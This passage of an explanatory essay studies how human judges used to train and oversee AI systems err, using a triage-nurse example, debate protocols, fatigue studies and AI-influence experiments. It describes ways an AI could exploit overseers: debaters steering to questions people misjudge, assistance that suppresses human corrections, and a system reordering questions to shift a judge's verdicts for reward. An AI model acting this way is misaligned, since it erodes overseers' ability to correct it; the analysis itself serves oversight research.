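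A more radical response is to stop looking for correctness. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* proposes understanding meaning through agreement between people's dispositions or, for an isolated speaker, through the stability of that speaker's own dispositions. In triage, a stability test would count a nurse's judgment as an error only if it departed from that nurse's usual judgments. An agreement test would also catch a nurse whose usual judgments differ from other nurses', but it would miss a mistake that the whole profession makes.

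The hospital can also check triage judgments against what later happened to the callers. There is no comparable record of whether a reply was helpful or a request was harmful, and people often train AI systems on such judgments.

### Can a system separate aims from mistakes?

The hidden-type model separates what the nurse wants (θ) from what the nurse does, which seems to give it an advantage, but the system still has to infer θ from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine θ.

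They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the person's aims, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the aims are.

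Even if the system knew every verdict the nurse would ever give, it could therefore explain them in at least these ways:

- The nurse wants to give exactly these verdicts and always picks the best option.
- The nurse has no aims and gives these verdicts out of habit.
- The nurse wants to give the opposite verdicts and always picks the worst option.
- The nurse wants urgent callers to get help quickly, and overlooks heart attacks without chest pain.

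These explanations predict identical answers, so asking more questions can't distinguish them. But they call for different actions from a system meant to help. The first supports copying the nurse, the third supports reversing every verdict, and the fourth supports correcting a few.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not help to choose between these. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the nurse's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The first three explanations add almost nothing to this minimum, while the fourth also has to describe a bias. Reversing the signs of both the aims and the planner in any explanation also yields an opposite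 one of about the same length. The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is short.

The solution is to assume something about people that observation cannot establish, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a "normative assumption". The noisy-choice formula, for example, assumes that people choose better options more often. This rules out both the nurse who always picks the worst option and the nurse who regularly overlooks one kind of heart attack. Suppose the system considers it equally likely that the nurse values "now" more for such callers or values "can wait" more, with a difference of 1 between the options in either case. With β = 2, five verdicts of "can wait" make the second possibility e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the first, so the system becomes almost certain that the nurse wants these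 callers to wait.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using a lower β where cognitive bias is likely, so that those answers count for less. With β = 0.5, the same five verdicts would make the wrong conclusion only 12 times as likely, but 20 verdicts would bring that factor back to 22,000. The method also requires someone to know beforehand where bias is likely.

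Known outcomes can provide that knowledge. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work that estimates how people err by studying tasks in which their aims are clear. In a driving task, for instance, researchers could estimate a driver's skill because they knew the driver wanted to avoid obstacles. A hospital could study the nurse's errors on old calls in the same way, but it would have to assume that the nurse errs similarly on new ones.

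Sometimes a system can also find a bias by changing what the person experiences. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models someone who repeatedly chooses between options, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. A biased person sometimes sees a failure as a success. Suppose that two treatments work 60 and 20 per cent of the time, and that the person mistakes half of all failures for successes. The treatments will then seem to work 80 and 60 per cent of the time. This person's choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose treatments really work that often, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which person it is.

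A person with confirmation bias discounts failures more strongly the more they already believe in an option. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer can detect this bias by making a confidently held option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person will abandon the option, while a biased one will keep choosing it. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer starts with just two precise hypotheses about how the person learns. The test can't detect every bias, such as one that makes a person miss some successes but recognise every failure. It would also be a poor way to study triage nurses at work, because it requires deliberately causing failures.

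Limited attention creates regular errors without any bias of this kind. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds of preferring one option to another as

η + β·Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the person would find after full consideration, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for the option listed first. Take two comparisons with η = 0. In one, Δ is 0.1 and β is 2; in the other, Δ is 2 and β is 0.1. The person picks the better option 55 per cent of the time in both. The first choice is hard because the options are nearly equal, and the second because an important difference is hard to notice. Xing proved that comparisons alone cannot generally separate value, attention and defaults.

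Uneven attention can even produce a wrong ranking from answers that are right more often than not. Suppose caller A is the most urgent, then B, then C. The nurse picks A over B and A over C 52.5 per cent of the time each, but picks B over C 62 per cent of the time because that difference is the easiest to notice. The standard method gives each caller one urgency score and fits the scores to all three percentages. It places B above A because B's wide margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Collecting more answers would increase the system's confidence in this wrong order.

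Xing found more circular patterns than chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models' replies. No single set of scores can represent these patterns. In a separate experiment on visual comparisons, response times provided information about the size of a difference that single choices did not. A system might therefore learn something from how long the nurse hesitates, though it would have to treat the time as part of the answer.

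### Planning for errors that nobody can locate

A hospital that knows where its nurse goes wrong can route those callers to someone else. In May 2025, UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposed a way for debate to cope with the errors that remain. It starts from the assumption that

P(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε when x is drawn from μ,

where μ is a probability distribution over questions and ε is a small number such as 0.01. Nobody needs to know which answers are wrong. H no longer defines what is correct here, since an answer of H can be false.

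Prover A again argues for a claim and prover B against it, but B can now change some of the person's answers. B chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ, and whenever the debate puts a marked question to the person, B may replace the answer with any other. The questions the person really gets wrong are one set that B could mark, and B will look for the most damaging set, so an argument that survives B's changes would also survive the person's errors. If both provers have unlimited computing power, A can win exactly when such an argument exists. UK AISI leaves open what happens when their computing power is limited.

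In the hospital's audit, A claims that the dispatch system disagrees with the correct verdict on at most 500 of 10,000 callers. Let μ give each caller in the log the same probability and let ε be 1 per cent, so B can change 100 verdicts. If the system disagrees with the nurse on 380 callers, B can raise the count only to 480, and A wins. If it disagrees on 420, B can raise the count to 520, and A loses even if all of the nurse's verdicts were right. The audit can therefore no longer confirm a claim that is true by a margin of fewer than 100 callers.

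The weak point is the choice of μ. The assumption allows the person to be wrong on one per cent of questions drawn from μ, but a debate may draw all its questions from that one per cent. If μ covers all 1,048,576 possible callers equally, the nurse could be wrong about 10,485 of them without violating the assumption, and those could include everyone in the log. AI systems trained to win debates may learn to steer towards strange questions that people get wrong.

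UK AISI therefore distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that trained debaters end up asking. Researchers can run the debaters to see what they ask, and could use those questions to define μ. But experience with ordinary questions is then a poor guide to how often people err on the debaters' questions.

B's rule is also far too large to write down, because it covers every possible question. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of B, called Cliff, that can be queried on whether to mark any given question, and restoring it to its saved state after each query. The verifier can test Cliff on random questions drawn from μ to check that it marks at most a fraction ε of them, which takes none of the person's time. However, Cliff would need to have worked out in advance which answers to change.

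A reader of the proposal raised a more basic objection. In the reader's example, the person is replaced with a *halting oracle*, which tells whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to that program, so B can change all the relevant ones, and A is unlikely to win unless it can prove its claim without the oracle.

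The same objection applies to the nurse. If μ gives all possible callers equal weight, a debate about whether one caller should go straight through depends on a single verdict out of a million, and B can always change it. A debate about whether at least half of all possible callers should go straight through is safer, because if the true share is 60 per cent, B cannot lower it below 59. So the protocol suits claims that depend on many answers spread widely over μ, much like the ε-robust programs for which a single prover is enough. Many important claims instead depend on a few answers about one particular case.

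Readers also asked how to choose ε when the questions have no known answers, and UK AISI suggested two methods. The first is to put more effort into answering some questions, for instance by giving a team of experts more time, and compare the results with the usual answers. For an ε of 1 per cent, 300 random callers would be enough, the same number as for testing a proposed rule, though the team would miss any errors it shares with the nurse. The second is to raise ε until the debates stop being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest margin for error that the task allows, which may be smaller than the person's actual error rate.

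### Errors that depend on what the AI has claimed

People's error rates can also depend on whether they have seen an AI system's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was to be right. They then read an answer by a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

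GPT-4 answered about 75 per cent of the questions correctly. Participants' final answers were correct about 73 per cent of the time with the research questions and 74 per cent without them. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have done slightly better and saved about 16 hours of research.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, which is a reason for some extra confidence. If a search turns up a contradiction for 30 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones, finding none should raise the probability that an answer is right from 75 to 80 per cent. But finding a contradiction should lower confidence by much more, since contradictions are six times as common for wrong answers. Over many wrong answers, a careful researcher's confidence,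 measured in log odds as Recchia and colleagues did, should therefore fall on average. The participants' confidence rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to whatever supported GPT-4.

They were somewhat critical, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong. The task was also hard. Experts judged that only 39 per cent of the suggested research questions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results concern two simple methods and non-experts, and that stronger methods such as debate over several turns may do better.

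An earlier experiment of theirs had a similar outcome. People who could chat freely with GPT-3.5 got 69 per cent of questions right, compared with 75 per cent for the AI system alone. People who also saw its arguments for both answers got 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the AI's score.

In the oracle model, "Which answer is right?" and "Which answer is right, given that GPT-4 chose A?" are therefore different questions, and H may answer the second one worse. People also tend to make errors on the same questions, the ones the AI gets wrong, so a majority vote would remove few of these errors. An estimate of ε based on questions that people answered without help could be far too low for a debate in which they know what the AI has claimed.

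### When the person makes mistakes in checking

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes the person's mistakes in its calculation. In its main example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. An organiser checks requirements chosen at random, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and rejects the claim at the first failure. Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and c a lower limit on the chance that the organiser executes a check correctly. In the worst case every badly executed check passes, so a false claim passes a check with probability at most

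q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each pass, and accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the AI system replies. If the claim is true and the AI system always gives adequate replies, the organiser accepts it after n checks with probability at least cⁿ. For δ = 0.05 the results are:

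| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim (1 − q) | Organiser's reliability (c) | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 32 | 3% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 6 | 53% |

The organiser's mistakes therefore do harm mainly by causing true claims to be rejected, since a true claim must pass every check. A few powerful checks are better than many weak ones, provided the organiser can carry them out just as reliably.

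These guarantees require the limit c to hold for every check, regardless of the AI system's last reply or the organiser's earlier mistakes. Fresh error can meet this condition, but persistent error may not. An organiser who always reads 12:15 a.m. as just after noon will get certain checks wrong every time, so c is 0 for those checks. A schedule whose only conflict falls at that hour will pass any number of checks. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that the condition could also fail because a person may become less reliable when a trusted system gives a plausible wrong answer.

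## How do fatigue, learning and the asking itself change the answers?

The mistakes considered so far leave the person unchanged, but answering questions can change them. After 200 questions, a nurse may be tired, may have a clearer idea of what "urgent" means, or may be answering more like an AI system whose answers appeared next to the questions.

### An oracle with a memory

In H: X → Y, the answer depends only on the question. To allow for a person who changes, let s be the person's state, meaning everything about them at that moment that affects their answers. Then

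answer = H(x, s) and s′ = f(s, x),

where s′ is the state after question x. Both H and f can involve chance. At any one moment the nurse is still an ordinary oracle, H(·, s), but nobody can put two questions to that oracle, because the first question replaces s with s′.

For example, suppose that callers have a severity between 0 and 1, that the nurse sends through anyone above a cutoff s, and that each caller pulls the cutoff a tenth of the way towards their own severity:

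s′ = s + 0.1·(x − s).

When the cutoff s is 0.5, the nurse sends a caller at 0.52 straight through. After three callers at 0.9, the cutoff is 0.61, and the same caller has to wait. A system that modelled the nurse as a stochastic oracle would record the difference as independent random error. If the system repeated the same list in the same order every morning, and the nurse always started at 0.5, the answers would be identical each day and the system would have no evidence that order mattered.

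Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, compared about 60 methods for choosing what to ask annotators, the people who label data for an AI system. They sort models of the annotator by what the chance of a correct answer depends on:

- *Uniform* performance depends only on the person. Someone might read any handwritten digit correctly 90 per cent of the time.
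- *Annotation-dependent* performance also depends on the correct answer. The person might recognise 90 per cent of 1s but only 70 per cent of 7s.
- *Query-dependent* performance also depends on the individual question, such as a 7 that looks like a 2.

An annotator model can treat performance as constant or *time-varying*. Of the 21 models that Herde and colleagues tabulate, 19 keep it constant. One of the exceptions lets each person's accuracy drift at random from one step to the next. The other sends each question both to the person who seems to know most about it and to the one who seems to know least, so that the second can learn from the first.

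Random drift is still simpler than f(s, x), because it doesn't depend on the questions. Active learning usually makes the even simpler assumption that the oracle is always right and always available, as Calma, Reitmaier and colleagues (2015) explain in *A New Vision of Collaborative Active Learning*. They propose designing the exchange so that the experts learn too, which would make f an advantage.

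### Do tired people judge differently?

The best-known evidence that fatigue changes answers comes from parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end, and the rate returned to about 65 per cent after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision of leaving things as they are. Unfavourable rulings were also quicker, taking 5.2 minutes on average compared with 7.4 for favourable ones. In the notation above, s would be the number of cases since the last meal.

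This interpretation requires that the cases late in a session resemble the early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that they did, because the order depended mainly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing which cases came next. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, re-examined the data, added 227 decisions and interviewed people involved in the hearings. They argued that prisoners were more likely to have a lawyer with them shortly after a break. Suppose that judges grant 40 per cent of requests from prisoners with lawyers and 10 per cent of the rest. If the prisoners with lawyers go first, the approval rate will fall from 40 to 10 per cent during the session even if no judge tires.

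Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, suggested that judges may also try to keep sessions to a certain length and so avoid starting a long case just before a break. Since favourable rulings take longer, the last cases of a session would then be mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations suggest that the original analysis overestimated the effect. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* goes further and dismisses the finding because the drop is too large for any psychological mechanism. The original study gives some support to this doubt, because Danziger and colleagues surveyed lawyers and parole board members and found that neither group knew about the pattern, although a fall from 65 per cent to nearly zero several times a day should be hard to miss.

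*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, found a similar but weaker pattern in new data from the same setting. The pattern held both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and there was little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length. The effect may well be real, but the original study's famous figures are a poor guide to its size. People still often cite those figures to argue for automating legal decisions, a practice that *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) criticises.

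The more recent *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) examined 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses at a Swedish medical advice line. The nurses rated each caller's urgency from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). Before seeing the data, Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, to be safe, and more often choose the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint.

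Morning and afternoon shifts overlap, so for part of each day tired and fresh nurses take calls from the same queue. During the overlap, the morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and the afternoon nurses just over half an hour, but the morning nurses' ratings were only 0.07 of a point higher. A comparison of calls just before and just after breaks showed no effect in the predicted direction either. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

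The share of callers rated "immediately" rose from 14.8 per cent at around eight in the morning to 21.1 per cent at around midnight, which could look like an effect of fatigue. Andersson and colleagues attribute little of this rise to fatigue, because different people call at different hours. They also criticise earlier research because few studies fixed their hypotheses in advance and many different patterns could have counted as fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 studies of decision fatigue, including one of 605,835 forecasts by financial analysts, whose accuracy fell as they issued more forecasts in a day.

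The Swedish study makes it unlikely that an ordinary shift moves a triage nurse's average rating by much, but it did not measure whether the ratings were correct. If tired nurses rated some callers too high and others too low, the average could stay the same while accuracy fell. The nurses also had software to guide them through each call, which may have kept their standards steady.

This matters for methods that try to avoid sending questions to tired people. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning Using a Mood and Fatigue-Aware Recommender System*, Mortágua (2025) ranks the available annotators for each question by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. In tests on five data sets, ranging from wine quality to handwritten digits, this produced fewer wrong labels than a ranking that ignored mood and fatigue. The improvement in the trained model's accuracy was smaller. However,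 the annotators were simulated, and Mortágua programmed them to become less accurate as they tired. The tests therefore show how much the method helps if fatigue reduces accuracy, and it may help little with triage nurses on an ordinary shift.

### Missing what seldom appears

People make mistakes when they are tired from a lot of work, but also when they have very little to do. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. A nurse who takes a new call every few minutes is unlikely to lose vigilance this way, but the risk is more serious for someone who watches an AI system that seldom fails. The Swedish results don't cover that situation.

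People can also miss rare things while fully alert. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for tools in cluttered images, much like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The images with tools were no harder to search when tools were rare, but people had learned from the many images without tools to stop searching sooner.

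A hospital could badly misjudge a nurse because of this effect. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 callers need help at once, and the nurse misses urgent callers at the same rates as people in the luggage experiment missed tools. A test in which half the cases are urgent would suggest that the nurse will miss about 7 of the 100 urgent callers, but at work the nurse would miss about 30. A system that learns by asking about borderline cases creates a similar mismatch, because it may collect "now" and "can wait" in nearly equal numbers, while at work the nurse would answer "now" far less often.

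Not every shift of this kind is an error. Let p be the share of urgent callers. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the nurse should say "now" when

P(evidence | urgent) / P(evidence | not urgent) > (1 − p)/p · (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the evidence must favour "urgent" by more than 1 to 1 when half of callers are urgent, and by more than 99 to 1 when 1 per cent are. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold at 1 per cent falls to 1 to 1. The correct verdict on an ambiguous caller therefore depends on how common urgent callers are, which is not one of the 20 facts in the query.

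Rarity can also move a person's standard in the other direction. In 2018 David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The dots were in plain view, so people couldn't miss them, but their boundary for blue moved. A nurse who hears mostly mild complaints might similarly start treating a moderate one as urgent, as in the example with the moving cutoff. So a modeller can't choose f just from knowing that urgent callers are rare.

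### Standards that form while people use them

Learning can change answers for the better. In 2024 Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who graded a language model's output to help build an automatic grader, and described a pattern they called *criteria drift*. Although people need criteria to grade, they work those criteria out partly by grading. The participants added criteria when they met unexpected failures, and they reinterpreted existing criteria as they saw more of the model's output.

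Suppose the nurse grades 100 recorded calls by trainees. At the 40th call, the nurse realises that interrupting a frightened caller is a serious fault and marks it down from then on, so the first 39 grades follow a different standard from the rest. Averaging all 100 would produce a standard the nurse never held, and no single H fits both groups of answers.

People can also be unsure what they want until they have tried it. Lawrence Chan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in 2019 with a model called the *assistive multi-armed bandit*. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown at the start. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option in each round, but the system decides which one to try. The person experiences the reward, while the system sees only the suggestions. The noisy-choice formula is misleading here because it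 assumes people already know what each option is worth to them.

Suppose the nurse is trying out two ways of ending a call, A and B. The nurse is satisfied with A 80 per cent of the time and with B 50 per cent of the time, but doesn't know this yet and, say, always chooses whichever has the better average so far. If A disappoints on the first try and B then satisfies, A's average is 0 and B's will always be above 0, so the nurse will never return to A. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A system that treated the nurse's choices as settled preferences would assign an ever higher probability to the nurse preferring B.

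A different habit is to repeat an option after a good result and switch after a bad one. Without help, a nurse who does this chooses A about 71 per cent of the time and is satisfied with 71 per cent of calls. But each suggestion the nurse makes reveals how the last attempt went, so a system that models this habit can estimate how often each option works and settle on A, which raises the share of satisfactory calls to about 80 per cent. Chan and colleagues found more generally that people who do better alone do not always do better with assistance, because the result with assistance also depends on how much their choices reveal about their experience.

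When a person's early and late answers differ, which one should count depends on why they changed. If the change comes from experience, as with the trainees' calls, there is a good case for the late answer. The nurse would probably endorse it on seeing both, and could regrade the first 39 calls. If the change comes from fatigue, the early answer is better. The cause may not be clear from the answers alone. A nurse who sends fewer people straight through at the end of the day may have learned to recognise harmless symptoms or may have stopped asking enough questions.

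Later answers are not always better, even when people have learned from the earlier questions. If people adjust their criteria to what a language model usually produces, the model's outputs have helped set the standard they judge it by. If they had graded a different model first, they might have reached a different standard with equal confidence. Regrading may not settle which answer to use either, because reviewing the first 39 calls could change the nurse's mind again.

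### Judging next to an AI system

An AI system's answers can affect a person through x, if they appear with the question, or through s, if earlier answers have changed how the person judges. The experiments by Recchia and colleagues, in which people grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, concerned influence through x.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the same kind of effect on a larger scale. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. For each question they took the most common answer among three people. One form of assistance showed people three possible answers from the AI model Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, this assistance lowered the share of correct majority answers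 from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5 per cent without assistance and 61.7 per cent with it), because people did better on the questions that Sonnet got right.

On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 81.2 per cent. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would not see that it was losing the corrections it needs from people. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish that the assistance caused the differences. They measured people's answers while the assistance was present, so the results don't show whether people would judge differently afterwards.

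Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot examined the second kind of influence in experiments with 1,401 people, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In one, people glanced at 12 faces and said whether the faces looked happier or sadder on average. They answered "sad" slightly too often, 53 per cent of the time. An AI system trained on their answers said "sad" 65 per cent of the time. New participants then gave their own answer to each set of faces before they saw the system's, so any shift in these first answers must have come from earlier questions. As they worked with the system, their first answers went from about 50 per cent "sad" to about 56 per cent.

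Working with other people did not produce a comparable shift, and participants often underestimated how much the AI system had influenced them. But people who worked with an accurate system became more accurate. In the hospital, hiding the dispatch system's verdict until the nurse has answered keeps it from influencing that answer, but it can still influence the nurse's later answers. A new system trained on those later answers may copy the old system's tendencies along with the nurse's judgment.

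### What can the hospital do about it?

The right remedy depends on what is changing the nurse:

| What changes the nurse | What s has to record | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Work done since the last break | Rest |
| Loss of vigilance | Time spent watching with little to report | A change of task |
| Rarity of urgent callers | The mix of recent callers | Urgent practice cases with feedback |
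| Learning | The cases seen so far | Regrading earlier cases |
| Influence of an AI system | The system's answers seen so far | Asking nurses who have not worked with it |

Breaks are easy to arrange, but the Swedish nurses rated callers much the same before and after them, so breaks may not do much for routine triage. They also would not undo learning. There is better evidence for using practice cases to counter the effects of rarity. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a good standard when targets became rare again.

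Repeating questions can show whether a person's answers have changed. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five chemistry researchers graded 30 questions and five duplicates. Five duplicates can expose a very erratic grader but reveal little about a fairly steady one. Someone who changes their answer to 45 per cent of repeated questions still has a 5 per cent chance of repeating all five answers. Pooling the duplicates from all five graders gives 25 comparisons. If all 25 matched, and the comparisons were independent, that would rule out an average rate of change above about 11 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Telling drift from random wavering also requires looking at the direction of the changes, for instance whether later verdicts were consistently stricter.

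Randomising the order of callers prevents the system from confusing differences between callers with differences between early and late answers. The parole study lacked this randomisation, and the Swedish phone queue largely provided it. But randomisation only averages over the nurse's states and does not reveal the answer in any particular one. If the cutoff moves with recent callers, a caller at 0.52 will go straight through after some sequences and wait after others. The average therefore depends on the mix of sequences in the study.

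Discarding old answers is a compromise between drift and noise. Suppose each answer gives the system a reading of the nurse's cutoff with a random error of 0.1, and the cutoff rises by 0.0001 per answer. The average of the last w readings lags behind the current cutoff by about 0.0001·w/2, and its random error is 0.1/√w. The total error is therefore roughly

√((0.0001·w/2)² + 0.1²/w),

which is smallest at w ≈ 126. Using the last 126 readings gives an error of about 0.011, whereas using the last thousand gives 0.05. However many answers the hospital has stored, only about the latest 126 are worth averaging. This works when the nurse has learned something. If the drift comes from fatigue or from an AI system's influence, the hospital would be keeping the wrong answers.

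### A hidden type that moves

A more ambitious remedy is to estimate s and correct for it. Suppose a fresh nurse errs on 5 per cent of callers and a tired one on 25 per cent, each call makes a fresh nurse tired with probability 0.02, and the system starts with a probability of 0.2 that the nurse is tired. After question x and answer y, the new belief is

P(s′ | x, y) ∝ Σ_s P(s′ | s, x)·P(y | x, s)·P(s),

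scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The system now asks about a caller whose correct verdict it already knows. If the nurse gets it wrong, the probability of "tired" rises to 0.56; if the nurse gets it right, the probability falls to 0.18. The system could then give less weight to the nurse's next verdicts or suggest a break.

The state s is private to the nurse and affects what the nurse does, and the system must infer it from the answers. It is therefore a hidden type that changes over time. The designer has to supply a list of possible states, a prior over them, a rule for how each state affects answers, and a rule for how states change. The oracle model was attractive mainly because it avoided such assumptions. An assistance game with a fixed θ doesn't need a rule for how states change, so an oracle with a memory can require more assumptions than the model it was meant to replace.

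The algorithms that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published in July 2026 show what a moving type makes possible. Let θ_t be the person's type in round t of T, and r the shared reward, which both see. The benchmark is the best pair of fixed policies that anyone could have chosen with hindsight, one turning types into the person's actions and the other turning those actions into the system's responses. The *assistance regret* is

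α · max Σ_t r(π_person, π_system; θ_t) − (the total reward they actually earned),

where α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. They prove that the regret can grow as slowly as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Halving the bound on this shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about 4 times as many if person and system agree on a code beforehand. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 63 per cent of the benchmark unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different, RP and NP, are the same.

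The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, to change policy rarely enough for the system to keep up, and to have a sequence of types that is settled before the game begins. The last condition would fit a nurse whose tiredness depends only on the time, but it excludes a state that changes with the questions, which is the defining feature of s′ = f(s, x). Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist well when the next type can depend on earlier play. One reason may be that the formula for regret compares all policies on the same sequence of types, although other questions would have left the nurse in a different state.

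A type that can change gives the system a lasting reason to ask. In the earlier example of the cautious or sparing nurse, the system had no reason to ask again once the probability of "cautious" reached 0.96. Suppose the nurse now has a 5 per cent chance each day of switching type. Without further answers, the probability of "cautious" falls to 0.91 after one day and 0.87 after two. By the second day, the system has a 13 per cent chance of being wrong, while the nurse errs 12 per cent of the time, so asking is worthwhile again.

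It also gives the system a new way to go wrong. Suppose the system earns a reward whenever the nurse from the earlier example, whose cutoff starts at 0.5 and follows recent callers, approves an ambulance. A caller at 0.45 would normally have to wait, but if the system first asks about two callers at 0.1, the cutoff falls to 0.42 and the nurse approves an ambulance for the caller at 0.45. Every answer is honest, and the system has not misdescribed anyone. It has only chosen the order of the questions, which would make no difference to an oracle without memory.

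*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and expertise-limited verification. Modelling s addresses the context-sensitive part of the first and, where attention fades predictably, part of the third. It does not increase throughput, because the nurse can still take only one call at a time. Tracking one nurse more closely cannot resolve disagreement about values, because that disagreement is between people, each with their own H and s. A nurse who struggles to work out what would have happened to a caller under a different decision may struggle just as much when well rested.

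Expertise is more complicated because people can acquire it. A nurse who cannot yet check an AI system's claim about a rare heart condition might answer more reliably after a well-chosen series of questions and explanations. A different series might only make the nurse more willing to agree. Both series change the nurse's state s through f, and the system cannot tell teaching from persuasion by whether the nurse's answers move towards its own. The hospital would need to test the nurse on cases with known outcomes, including some that the AI system gets wrong, to find out whether the nurse has become better at telling the system's correct claims from its mistakes.
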